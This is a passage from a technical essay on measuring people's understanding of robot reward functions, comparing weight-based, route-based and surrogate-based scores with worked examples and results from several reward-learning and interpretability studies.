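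One way to tell Ben and Jon apart is to ask for the weights as well as the route. Let ξ_V be the best route under the reward that the person reports. Then

R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H) = [R(ξ*) − R(ξ_V)] + [R(ξ_V) − R(ξ_H)].

The first bracket is the return lost through the person's belief, and the second is the return lost through planning. Ben's regret is 1 + 0 and Jon's is 0 + 1. The second bracket can be negative. If Ben made an arithmetic mistake and drew A, his regret would be 1 − 1 = 0 even though his belief is false. The method requires people who can report weights, and it needs a rule for choosing ξ_V when two routes tie under the reported reward.

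A researcher who can't rely on reported weights could compare groups or change the task:

- A control group could see the robot's weights first, as in the test with pairs of trips. It is even more useful here, because drawing a route also requires people to find the alternatives.
- People could choose from a menu, as they did in Huang and colleagues' car study, but with each route's feature totals already added up. A menu would have shown Jon route A.
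- A computer could do the planning. The person would move sliders for the three weights until the route on the screen was the one she expected the robot to take. She might learn from the display as she went, though, and many slider settings would give the same route.
- The researcher could test the same trade-off in a bare room and in a cluttered one. Someone who is wrong only in the cluttered room probably has trouble planning.

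The distinction matters most when a person's answers determine what they are taught next. In the 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, the teaching program kept a running model of each person's beliefs and treated every wrong route as evidence about the weights that person had in mind. If Ben or Jon drew B, such a program would infer that p ≤ 1.5 + 2r, which is true of Ben's belief but false of Jon's. It would then show them both that the robot avoids people, which Jon already knows. However, the model allows for some error, because weights on the wrong side of an inequality become exponentially less probable with distance from the boundary but are not ruled out at once. Jon's weights are close to the boundary, so they would remain fairly probable after one slip.

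Several wrong answers can reveal more about a person's beliefs than one can. Narayan searched the wrong routes from an earlier study for common misconceptions, and in one test found two different wrong routes through mud with the same return. Both fitted the belief that mud is less than twice as bad as a step. Exact-match scoring would treat them only as two wrong answers. When a person's errors in several rooms all fit one false belief, she probably holds it. But Jon may overlook paths behind furniture in every room, which could make his errors look just as consistent.

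People's own explanations can help here. Narayan asked 25 of the participants to explain their answers in writing, and two coders sorted the 363 explanations by type, agreeing on 78% of those they both coded. Fifteen people wrote mostly about the costs of features and the trade-offs between them, and two wrote mostly about repeating what they had seen in earlier demonstrations. People who copy can name the right route without any belief about the reward, so exact match alone would give them too much credit. Those who reasoned about trade-offs generally predicted routes better, but no other group had more than four people. Some participants wrote very little or gave nonsensical answers, from which a researcher could not tell whether the belief or the planning was at fault.

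## Rewards held in neural networks without named features

So far, a researcher could look up the coffee robot's three weights. Suppose its maker replaces them with a neural network that takes a camera image of the room before and after each step and outputs the reward for that step. If each image has 100 by 100 pixels, the network's input is a list of 20,000 brightness values, and none of them stands for the rug. The network has perhaps millions of weights, but they connect its internal units to one another, and none of them is a number of points per metre of rug. A visitor who says "it loses points on the rug" could be right, but the researcher can't check her claim by looking up a weight.

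Many current robot rewards are held in neural networks without named features. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists models that take images or video and a task description, and output an estimate of progress, success or long-term value. Some split the output into parts, such as task stage and progress, but these parts describe how far the robot has got, not which properties of its behaviour matter. Merker and colleagues' robot arm could name the feature it was uncertain about only because its designers had supplied a list of features.

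The network can still compute a return for any trip, so researchers can still score preferences, regret and EPIC distance. But they no longer have known features and weights to compare against, which cosine similarity and ranking overlap require. Instead, they could use the network's outputs on chosen inputs, fit a simple reward over named features, look for concepts inside the network, or change one property of an input and record how the reward changes.

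### Outputs on chosen inputs

The most direct way to check a belief about a learned reward is to compare it with the network's outputs, because the robot optimises them. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses outputs to find out what a network learned in a small simulated world. An agent moves through an 11-by-11 grid and earns 1 point when it covers a goal, which is in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The researchers trained the network on steps taken by an expert program to predict this reward from the images before and after each step. On ordinary steps, the network's outputs closely matched the true reward.

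They then computed a saliency map, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The output depended mainly on the second image, which was odd because only the first image shows where the goal was once the agent covers it. The researchers guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible after the step and 1 if not. They tested this with hand-drawn images. With no goal anywhere, the output was close to 1. With a goal in each corner and the agent covering one of them, it was close to 0, and with many goals it was strongly negative.

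Suppose Kim believes that the network gives 1 for reaching a goal, and Leo believes that it gives 1 whenever no goal is visible.

| Situation | Network | Kim | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent covers the only goal | about 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The image contains no goal | about 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent covers one of two goals | about 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best behaviour with two goals | go to a goal | go to a goal | anything |
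| Best behaviour if some object deletes all goals | go to the object | go to a goal | go to the object |

Leo describes the network better, but he is wrong about the room with two goals. His rule gives 0 for every step there, so he expects the agent to have no preference. The network's actual outputs were about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, and agents trained on them earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. Kim predicts this correctly, but from a false account of the network. The last row describes a thought experiment by Michaud and colleagues in which the learned reward would send the agent to the wrong place.

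The same researchers trained networks on Atari games and blurred each region of the screen in turn to see which ones affected the output. The ball's position mattered most in Breakout, while the Seaquest network relied most on the score display, which changes when a point is earned. Someone who said the Seaquest network rewards hitting targets would be right about when the reward arrives but wrong about what it depends on.

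A researcher can check a belief about the reward exactly against the network's outputs, but only for the inputs they try. If Kim had been tested only on the expert's steps, she would have got every answer right.

### Simplifying the reward without changing what it favours

Jenner and Gleave's method searches a reward's equivalence class for the member that is easiest to read. It works on neural networks because it only needs their outputs. The method adds potential shaping to the original reward, using a second neural network as the potential, and trains that second network to make the shaped reward as simple as possible. One measure of complexity is the average of log(1 + |r|) over a set of steps, and another is the average change in reward from one step to the next.

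These measures can rank the same rewards differently. On clear floor, the coffee robot's reward gives −1 for moving a metre in any direction, while Dee's gives 0 towards the table, −2 away from it and about −1 to either side. Averaged over the four directions, the first measure is 0.69 for the robot's reward and 0.62 for Dee's, and lower is better. The robot's reward does better on the second measure because it never changes from step to step. A researcher who used the simplified reward as an answer key would therefore mark Dee's progress bonus correct or incorrect depending on the measure. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people several simplified versions.

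The simplified reward doesn't name any features either, so a person still has to look at a picture of it and decide whether it penalises rugs. Some networks also have no simple equivalent. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise left in their learned rewards probably reflects real errors in those rewards. If so, a visitor who described a clean reward would be describing the one that training was meant to produce, not the one that was learned.

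### Fitting a surrogate

A surrogate is a simple reward over named features that approximates the network. To build one for the coffee robot, a researcher could film 500 trips, record the network's return for each, and measure the metres travelled in total, near a person, and on the rug. The researcher would then use regression to find the three weights that best predict the returns, and score the visitors' answers against those weights.

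The researcher also has to check how well the surrogate imitates the network on trips not used to fit it. The usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the surrogate's total squared error divided by the total squared error of always guessing the average. R² is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average.

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) trained a neural-network reward on demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. They described short stretches of behaviour with 46 hand-made features, such as the average distance from an object, and trained another network to predict the reward from these features. On new examples, the correlation between the predictions and the reward was at most 0.60, so the predictions could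 account for at most 36% of the variation in reward. They give several possible reasons, including too few training examples, information lost in the features, and a reward that often differed between apparently similar situations.

A reward model for a language model is a network that scores responses to prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how well five ratings of each response could explain its score. A network that scores student writing is a useful comparison, although its scores are not rewards. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) tried several ways of imitating one such network with named features, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

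| Study | What the network scores | Named description | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wehner and colleagues | behaviour in a simulated fire | 46 hand-made features | at most 36% |
| Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | responses to the same prompt | five ratings | 31–42% |
| Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | differences between prompts | five ratings | 6–33% |
| *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* | student writing | features chosen from theory | 33–57% |
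| *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* | student writing | random forest on observable features | 81–95% |

The last two rows concern the same scoring network, so a low figure may reflect the researcher's choice of features or surrogate rather than a network that can't be described. But the better surrogate, a random forest, is harder to use as a key because it has no list of weights that a person could report. The researcher has to use another method to extract a ranking of features from it.

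The figures also depend on the environment. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), language models earned rewards from simulated users. Adding simple text features, such as hedging, to a harmfulness score as predictors of the reward raised R² by about 0.19 in two environments but barely at all in a third.

### Variation that doesn't affect choices

R² can be low for a reason that doesn't affect the robot's choices. Suppose the coffee robot's network gives every trip 10 extra points in a bright room. The three features can't explain this bonus, so R² falls, but the robot still chooses the same route in any room.

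Similarly, training a reward model on comparisons between responses to one prompt doesn't constrain a constant added to the scores of all responses to that prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the scores of six reward models, on data where people's ratings showed almost no such differences. A surrogate that reproduced everything except these differences would have an R² between 0.36 and 0.66, but it would still rank the responses to each prompt as the reward model does. The differences matter when someone selects responses across many prompts, just as the brightness bonus would matter if a robot could choose which room to work in.

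Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, avoid this problem by giving each prompt its own constant in the regression. They studied a reward model trained on people's preferences between 160,800 pairs of conversations. The language model GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features, and they regressed the reward on these labels. A text labelled harmless scored 2.09 points higher than one labelled harmful when the other labels were the same, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The coefficient for eloquence was 0.81. Before the model was trained on these pairs, the coefficients were −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. The belief that the model rewarded eloquence more than harmlessness would therefore have been correct before this training but wrong after it.

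These coefficients depend on the labels, though they look like the coffee robot's weights. Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models label 1% of the data. The models' labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness, but some of the labels for eloquence and sentiment were entirely uncorrelated. A different labeller could therefore produce a different weight for eloquence from the same network. The labels were also coarse. In 73% of the pairs, both texts had the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so someone who knew only how the network treated those two features couldn't tell which text it would score higher.

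### How a surrogate's errors spread

Researchers can avoid the problem with offsets by measuring how often the surrogate and the network rank pairs of trips in the same order. Suppose the two agree on 80% of held-out pairs, and a visitor agrees with the surrogate on 90%. Her agreement with the network could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, so her 90% agreement with the surrogate doesn't mean she understands 90% of what the robot has learned.

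Out of 100 pairs, say the surrogate is wrong about the network on 20, and the visitor disagrees with the surrogate on 10. If her 10 disagreements all fall among the 80 pairs where the surrogate is right, she is right about the network on 80 − 10 = 70 pairs. If they all fall among the 20 where the surrogate is wrong, she corrects it each time, because a pair has only two possible orders, and she is right on 80 + 10 = 90. If her disagreements are unrelated to the surrogate's errors, 2 fall among the 20 and 8 among the 80, so she is right on 80 − 8 + 2 = 74.

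The triangle inequality sets these limits, as it does for EPIC distances. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share a of the pairs and the person disagrees with the surrogate on a share b, the person disagrees with the network on between |a − b| and a + b. Agreement with the surrogate could also mislead a researcher about who understands the robot best. A visitor who knew the network perfectly would agree with this surrogate on only 80% of pairs, and would seem to understand less than the visitor who scored 90%. The researcher could be certain that the 90% visitor understood the network better than another person only if that person agreed with the surrogate on fewer than 50% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

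The researcher can avoid this uncertainty by using the network to rank pairs of trips. If the visitor answered questions about pairs, the researcher can compare those answers with the network's rankings, without the surrogate. If the visitor reported weights, the researcher can compute which trip in each pair has the higher return under those weights and compare the results with the network's rankings.

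The surrogate still gives a useful estimate of the best possible score. If the best weights anyone can find for distance, people and the rug agree with the network on 80% of pairs, a visitor whose weights agree on 77% has done nearly as well as the three features allow. She would seem to have missed almost a quarter of the reward if she were judged against 100%.

### Concepts inside the network

A researcher can also look inside the network for something that corresponds to the rug. When a network processes an input, its internal units take on values called activations. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, can break these activations down into a combination of a few patterns from a much larger set. If one pattern is active mainly when the robot is on a rug, the researcher can name it "rug" and measure how it affects the reward.

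*SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to the activations of a reward model for language and keeps the patterns rated most relevant to safety. It then tests those patterns by using them to corrupt and clean preference data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model itself, so that each score can be traced to a few patterns. A researcher could treat those patterns as a list of features and score people's beliefs against it.

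The names are the researcher's interpretation. A pattern called "rug" may also activate for a red blanket. Failing to find such a pattern wouldn't prove the visitor wrong, because the network could assign reward to rugs through the combined effect of many unnamed patterns.

A designer can also name the network's outputs. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey that describes most reward models as black boxes, gives the example of ArmoRM, which scores separate objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A person can report how the model weighs those objectives. But the network still computes each score from the text, so the same question arises about what its "helpfulness" score depends on.

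Finding a concept in the network also doesn't show how much it affects the reward. The final step of a typical language reward model multiplies the last activations by a list of weights and adds up the results. Linear attribution uses these weights to calculate how much each part of the network contributes to the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these contributions with causal importance, measured by intervening in the network, on about 695 pairs of responses for each of two reward models. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027, where 1 would mean that the two methods ranked the parts identically. A researcher who used linear attribution as the answer key could therefore mark people wrong for correctly saying what changes the reward. All these studies concern rewards for language models, and a network that takes camera images may be easier or harder to interpret.

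### Changing one property at a time

A researcher can also test the visitor's claim about the rug by changing the input, without a list of features or access to the inside of the network. The researcher could digitally remove the rug from a film of route A and run the network again. If the return rises by 2 points over the 4 metres of rug, the rug lowered the reward by half a point per metre on that trip.

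An edit usually changes more than one thing. Removing a red rug also removes a red area and a patterned texture, so the researcher should try other edits. If painting the rug grey raises the return as much as removing it, and putting a red blanket on the sofa lowers the return, the network responds to redness.

Edits to text have the same problem. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of their conversations, telling it to change only vocabulary and grammar. They measured how similar the rewritten texts were to the originals and analysed those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. The reward model's scores matched people's preferences on 71% of the rewritten pairs, compared with 74% before rewriting. When the preferred text became less positive in tone, the odds that the scores stopped matching people's preferences rose by about 13%. So the reward depended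 on tone, although nobody had intended it to.

Wehner and colleagues change the behaviour instead of the image. Their program takes part of a trajectory, finds a different series of actions from the same starting point, and reports the average reward of each. Since both trajectories can happen in the environment, this avoids impossible images. But the two trajectories usually differ in several properties, and the person has to work out which property caused the difference in reward.

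The effect of an edit can also depend on the rest of the scene. The rug might lower the reward by half a point per metre in an empty room and by 2 points when someone is nearby, perhaps because the network learned from films in which people stood on the rug. No single weight describes this. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, give evidence that such combinations matter in reward models for language. They added four named features, including response length and toxicity, to ten reward models. The models' scores for identifying the response that people preferred rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual features had weak effects, but their interactions influenced what the models learned. The study measured how well the models predicted preferences, so it doesn't show how much of a reward these four features explain.

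An edit-based key should therefore include several scenes and report the range of effects as well as the average. If the rug changes the reward by −0.5 in one scene and −2 in another, a visitor is right to say that it always lowers the reward, but a single weight of −1.25 is wrong for both scenes.

### Can a belief in human concepts be true of the network?

Suppose the network responds to red areas, and the rug is the only red thing on the floor. Kim says, "It loses points on the rug." Someone could object that this is false, because nothing in the network corresponds to rugs. Her statement would also lead her to expect, wrongly, that in other rooms the robot would avoid a grey rug and ignore a red doormat. The unstable labels in SEAL strengthen the objection. If labellers can't agree which texts are eloquent, "it rewards eloquence" may not be definite enough to be true or false.

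Kim correctly described what happens to the reward when the robot crosses the rug. She didn't claim that the network stores a concept of rugs. The original linear reward didn't store one either, since its program just multiplied a sensor reading by −0.5. An engineer had labelled that reading "metres on the rug", but the label played no part in the calculation. If the floor sensor had responded to anything soft, the "rug" weight would have applied to bath mats too. Named features therefore don't guarantee that a person's word and the robot's measurement refer to the same thing.

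I think the reply succeeds for claims with a stated scope. "In this room, crossing the rug lowers the reward" is true if edits and alternative routes support it, whatever is inside the network. "The robot dislikes rugs" also covers unseen rooms, and is false if the network responds to redness instead. The objection is right about people who want to change the network. An engineer who believed Kim might mistakenly collect more films of rugs instead of red objects. So before marking Kim's answer, a researcher should ask what she expects the robot to do on a grey rug.

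### Inputs outside the training data

Training shapes a network's outputs on inputs like those in the training data. On other inputs, the outputs may be arbitrary, though not necessarily random. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) concludes that reward models for language appear to inherit idiosyncratic biases from their base models. Two coffee robots that learned from the same films could therefore assign different rewards in a room full of mirrors if their networks had been trained differently beforehand.

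Such inputs belong in a test, even though no teacher intended the network's response to mirrors and a visitor can't work it out. The robot optimises the network's output in every room, including this one, and a planner that searches for high returns is more likely than a random choice of trips to find places where that output is too high. If a mirror raises the reward by 50 points, the robot will stand in front of it. A visitor who says that the robot only wants to deliver coffee is then wrong about its learned reward, however reasonable her belief.

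But a strange output doesn't always lead to strange behaviour. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display from Seaquest, the network's outputs became much noisier. Programs trained on those outputs still earned 540 points, 58% of the 934 earned by programs trained on the true reward. With the display in place, they earned 712 points, 41% of the 1,746 earned with the true reward. A visitor who predicted that the noisier reward would make the robot fail in the changed game would have been wrong.

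For unfamiliar inputs, it therefore makes more sense to ask people what the robot will do than how many points it will get. The researcher can find the answer by running the planner on the network. The trips the planner finds should also go into the set used to check a surrogate, because 80% agreement on ordinary films is little evidence of agreement on a trip to the mirror. A surrogate with no feature for mirrors would give that trip a low return because of the extra distance.

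## How the choice of level changes the measured accuracy

The table shows the scores of Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dee against the coffee robot's original weights, (−1, −3, −0.5). The last two columns use the 2023 demonstration score, which compares the return of the route each person expects with the best and worst returns in that room. People with equal scores share a rank.

| Respondent | Weight distance (lower is better) | Cosine | Ranking overlap | Route pairs | Living-room route | Kitchen route |
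|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.20 (3rd) | 1.000 (1st) | 1 (1st) | 6/6 (1st) | 1 (1st) | 1 (1st) |
| Ben | 0.60 (1st) | 0.997 (2nd) | 1 (1st) | 5/6 (3rd) | 0.875 (4th) | 1 (1st) |
| Cleo | 3.35 (4th) | 0.976 (3rd) | 0.50 (4th) | 5/6 (3rd) | 1 (1st) | 0 (4th) |
| Dee | 1.00 (2nd) | 0.955 (4th) | 0.57 (3rd) | 6/6 (1st) | 1 (1st) | 1 (1st) |

No two columns put the four people in the same order. Ben comes first on weight distance and last on the living-room route. Dee comes last on cosine but shares first place in every route column. Of the six pairs of people, only Ana and Cleo never swap places.

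Some of the changes in ranking come from faults in a formula. Ana would not be third on distance if the researcher had told everyone that a metre of travel loses one point. Dee is last on cosine because of a bonus that doesn't change any route. The disagreement about Ben and Cleo is harder to remove, because Ben is slightly wrong about people, Cleo is wrong about people and rugs, and whether either mistake matters depends on the room.

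The choice of level could decide which explanation method does better in an experiment, even if every result is reported honestly. Suppose a researcher compares two ways of explaining the robot. People who read a printed list of approximate weights end up with beliefs like Ben's, and people who spend an afternoon watching whole trips end up with beliefs like Dee's. The printed list does better on weight distance, cosine or ranking. Watching does better on route pairs or the living-room route, and the two methods tie in the kitchen.

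### Equal cosines, unequal behaviour

Wilde and Alonso-Mora studied such reversals in robots that learn a person's weights. The same calculation applies when a person estimates a robot's weights. The researcher finds the best trajectory under the estimated weights and scores it under the true ones.

Their first example is a robot that drives at constant speed along curves and can choose how tightly it turns. The reward penalises path length and jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration), with true weights of (0.5, 0.5). One estimate is (0.4, 0.6) and the other is (0.6, 0.4), so both have a cosine of 0.98 with the truth and the same squared error. Wilde and Alonso-Mora compare them on relative reward, the return of the chosen trajectory as a share of the best return, with the ratio inverted for negative returns so that 1 is still the maximum. In the first task, the first estimate scored 0.98 and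 the second 0.92. When the researchers moved the goal, the first scored 0.95 and the second chose a trajectory as good as the best. (The paper prints 0.1 for that last score, apparently a misprint, since it also gives the estimate a regret of zero.)

Neither weight-based measure could have predicted which estimate would do better, because a planner often changes its route in jumps. Around an obstacle, many different weights lead to the same tight detour until the weight on length is large enough for the planner to switch to the other side. Ben's penalty of 2.4 for people is just below the 2.5 at which the living-room route switches. The cosine measures how far his weights are from the robot's but does not show where the planner switches routes.

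To find out how common the problem is, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 random sets of weights for each of three robot problems. They picked some sets as the true weights and treated all 100 as estimates, without running any learning method. Repeating this with 40 random draws gave them 1,000 combinations of simulated user and task for each problem. The table gives the average correlations, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

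| Robot problem | Features | Cosine and relative reward | Relative reward in one task and in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot near people | 3 | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) |
| Simulated car | 4 | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) |
| Arm that serves drinks | 8 | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) |

A correlation of 0.45 means the cosine accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in reward. The negative correlations are more troubling, because there the estimates with higher cosines tended to produce less reward. For one simulated user of the mobile robot, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 had a relative reward below 0.25, after the researchers rescaled the values for each plot. In some other tasks, most estimates with a cosine above 0.5 came close to the best return, because the available trajectories hardly differed.

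The last column shows that a behaviour score from one task also predicts the score on the next only weakly, except for the drink-serving arm. Even there, a few combinations had negative correlations. For the car, the order of the estimates carried over better than their scores, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A single test is therefore more reliable for telling which of two people understands the car better than for predicting how well each would do on other tasks.

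These figures come from weights drawn uniformly at random, but people's mistakes probably follow patterns. Someone who has watched the coffee robot is more likely to exaggerate the penalty for people than to report a random number. The correlations for people could therefore be higher or lower, but the study shows that researchers can't assume they are high.

A reward that scores better on preferences can also produce worse behaviour. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) tested how well learned rewards ranked 400 held-out demonstrations (79,800 pairs), then trained programs on those rewards. Two of the rewards matched the true ranking better than two others but produced programs that performed far worse. The paper's explanation is that a reward can agree with the true one almost everywhere and still be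 wrong about a small, critical set of situations.

Ben and Cleo are a small example of the same thing. Each gets one of six pairs wrong. Ben's mistake is about A and B, the robot's two best routes, so he expects the wrong trip. Cleo's mistake is about C and D, which the robot never takes, so she still expects the right trip.

### How much a small weight error can lose

Wilde and Alonso-Mora's proof that a cosine below 1 does not limit the lost reward also covers squared weight error. Ben's belief is an example. Suppose a building has a short route that passes people for k metres and a clear route that is 2.5k metres longer. The robot takes the clear route, because the extra distance loses it 2.5k points and passing people would lose it 3k. Ben thinks the penalty for passing people is 2.4k, so he expects the robot to take the short route, which is worse by 0.5k. That difference is 1 point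 if k is 2 and 100 points if k is 200, and his cosine is 0.997 in both cases.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove what looks like the opposite. They study programs that learn from people's choices how to make decisions such as who should receive a donated kidney. If the absolute errors in the estimated weights add up to at most ε, then choosing by those weights loses at most 2ε. The proof has two steps:

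1. The value of any option under the wrong weights differs from its true value by at most ε.
2. The wrong weights can therefore overrate the option they favour by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε, so the favoured option is at most 2ε worse.

The first step requires each feature to vary by no more than 1. Flanigan and Si satisfy this by scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, but Ben's k has no upper limit. The two results differ because of this assumption about features, not because one uses the cosine and the other uses weight error. For weights of length one, a cosine close to 1 implies a small weight error too.

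The same reasoning gives a limit for the living room. Let δ be the list of feature totals for the robot's best route minus the list for the route a person expects. If w is the robot's weights and v the person's, then the regret is w·δ. The person thinks her own route is at least as good, so v·δ is zero or less, and

regret ≤ (w − v)·δ.

Ben's only error is 0.6 per metre near a person, and routes A and B differ by 2 such metres, so his regret can't exceed 1.2. It is 1. A researcher who didn't know which route he expects could use the largest difference between any two routes, which is 4 metres, and get a limit of 2.4. The same calculation for Cleo gives 18, but the best and worst routes are only 8 points apart, so this limit doesn't narrow down her regret, which is 0 in that room.

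A study that reports weight errors could therefore turn them into limits on regret by also reporting how much each feature's total over a whole trip varies. Totals are needed because a feature that never exceeds 1 at any moment can still add up to 200 on a long trip.

Long trips also make a loss in points look worse than it is. Ben's 100-point loss comes from a trip on which the robot itself loses more than 500. When a reward consists only of penalties, a researcher can instead divide each reported penalty by the robot's. Ben's ratios are 1, 0.8 and 1, so he understates a route's total penalty by at most a fifth and never overstates it. In any room, the route he thinks best has at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the lowest possible penalty. Cleo's ratios are 1, 2 and 4, so her route can have up to 4 times the lowest penalty. Ana's ratios are all 2, so the route she thinks best always has the lowest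 penalty.

These ratios are the same in metres and centimetres, and doubling every weight doesn't change the limits. A visitor who gets distance and people right but leaves out the rug has a cosine of 0.988, higher than Cleo's, but one of her ratios is zero, so there is no limit on how bad her expected route can be in a building with enough rugs. This method fails if the list of features is incomplete, and it can't handle Dee's bonus, which isn't a penalty.

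The measures still give different results in Flanigan and Si's setting, where the features are bounded. The researchers simulated people who had to choose between two options even when they were torn or indifferent. A learning program that assumed ordinary random errors then estimated these people's weights, for 40 sets of true weights. The weight errors were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The table shows the regret as a share of the available range of value, both averaged over 300 random decisions and for the worst possible decision.

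| How the simulated people settled such choices | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by the most important feature that favoured one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the option most similar to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Choosing by coin flip did the least damage on average, but choosing by the most important feature did the least in the worst case. Flanigan and Si explain that people who rely too heavily on an important feature at least err in favour of something they care about, whereas errors from coin flips can go in any direction.

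Flanigan and Si also found that the cosine closely tracked average regret, which seems to contradict the weak correlations Wilde and Alonso-Mora found. The likely reason is that Flanigan and Si averaged over hundreds of decisions, while Wilde and Alonso-Mora computed each correlation within one task. A slightly wrong weight changes the choice in only a few tasks, and the resulting jumps in regret tend to even out in a large average. The cosine may therefore be a reasonable guide to how someone will do across many varied rooms, but a poor one for a particular room.

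### Results from human studies

All the evidence so far comes from simulations or invented visitors. In *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, Sanneman and Shah (2023) gave people tests of reward understanding and applied factor analysis to the scores. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among scores. If all the tests measured one kind of understanding, a single quantity would be enough to explain those correlations.

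They found two kinds of alignment, which Sanneman's thesis calls feature alignment and policy alignment. Ranking features tests feature alignment, and demonstrating the best route tests policy alignment. This supports the idea, illustrated by the invented example, that how a person ranks against others can depend on the kind of test.

Two factors can still be related, and people who know the weights may well predict routes better too. The tests in each group also have similar formats, so part of the split may come from how people answer, by listing features or choosing behaviour, rather than from what they know. The policy tests also had weaker loadings, so their scores followed the underlying quantity less closely. Sanneman and colleagues attribute this to the extra difficulty of turning a reward into the best plan. If they are right, route scores depend more on things other than beliefs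 about the reward.

The same researchers used one test of each kind in their experiments with grouped grid squares and colours. People ranked the squares or colours by importance, then marked the best path through a grid. In the colour experiment, the path ran through coloured samples, and the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained. The charts explaining the rewards varied in distortion, which is the average squared error in guessing a reward from its region.

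Fifty-one people took part in the grid experiment and 47 in the colour experiment. The researchers excluded six from the first and two from the second for failed attention checks or incomplete answers, which left 45 in each. Each person answered questions about two reward functions, one smooth and one not. The table gives the rank correlations between distortion and each score. A strongly negative correlation means people did worse when the chart was less faithful.

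| Reward being explained | Ranking score | Demonstration score |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Grid, smooth rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Colours, smooth rewards | −0.47 | not significant |
| Colours, rewards with jumps | −0.40 | not significant |

More faithful charts improved understanding in both experiments as measured by the ranking test, but only in the grid experiment, not the colour experiment, as measured by the demonstration test.

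Sanneman and colleagues give two explanations for the colour result. The first is luck, since some people found the best path even when the chart was uninformative. If the path must be as short as possible, a five-by-five grid has 70 paths between opposite corners, so a random guess would rarely find a single best one. But its return would typically be about midway between the best and worst, which would earn roughly half marks and leave less room for a good chart to raise the score. The second explanation is the layout. In the grid experiment, the chart was a map of the same squares that people had to cross, whereas in the colour experiment they had to look up each sample's colour on a separate chart before they could plan.

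The colour result is also weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. When the researchers fitted one line to the demonstration scores for both colour rewards, the scores fell by 1.11 per unit of distortion, about half the 2.19 they found for grids. The drop was not significant (p = 0.12), but a study of 45 people could easily miss a real effect of that size.

The ranking correlations may be so strong partly because people had the chart in front of them while they answered. Anyone who reads the chart correctly gets the ranking it implies, so the score depends mostly on how good the chart is. The ranking question also ignored whether a reward was positive or negative. In the example participants saw, squares worth +1 and −1 tied for most important. Someone could rank all the squares correctly without knowing which to avoid, but would need to know that to mark a good path.

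The two tests also gave very different estimates of how much people understood. In the grid experiment, the fitted lines predict an average ranking score of 0.35 and an average demonstration score of 1.02 for a chart with no distortion. (The maximum is 1, but a straight line can exceed it.) For colours, the figures are 0.34 and 0.73. In the grid experiment, the same people with the same undistorted chart would seem to have understood about a third of the reward or all of it, depending on the test. Ranking 25 squares correctly means getting 300 comparisons right, whereas choosing a good path only requires knowing which squares are worth visiting.

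### Adding the scores together

A researcher could avoid choosing a level by adding up the scores from different tests with equal weight. Luck affects the score on any single test, but it tends to average out over several. Deciding before the study to report the total also prevents researchers from reporting only the test on which their method did best. And if people need several kinds of knowledge about a robot, it seems reasonable to include all of them in a measure of understanding.

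When the three scores are weighted equally, the combined result depends mostly on the ranking test, because its scores vary most among the four respondents. They range from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.83 to 1 for route pairs and 0.875 to 1 for the living-room route. A common remedy is to standardise each score before combining them, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

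| Respondent | Average of the three scores | Average after standardising |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Ben | 0.90 | −0.58 |
| Cleo | 0.78 | −0.52 |
| Dee | 0.86 | 0.25 |

Ben drops from second place to last, although nobody's answers have changed. Both versions can be described as weighting the tests equally. The standardised version also makes each person's score depend on who else took the test, so adding a fifth respondent could change the order of the first four.

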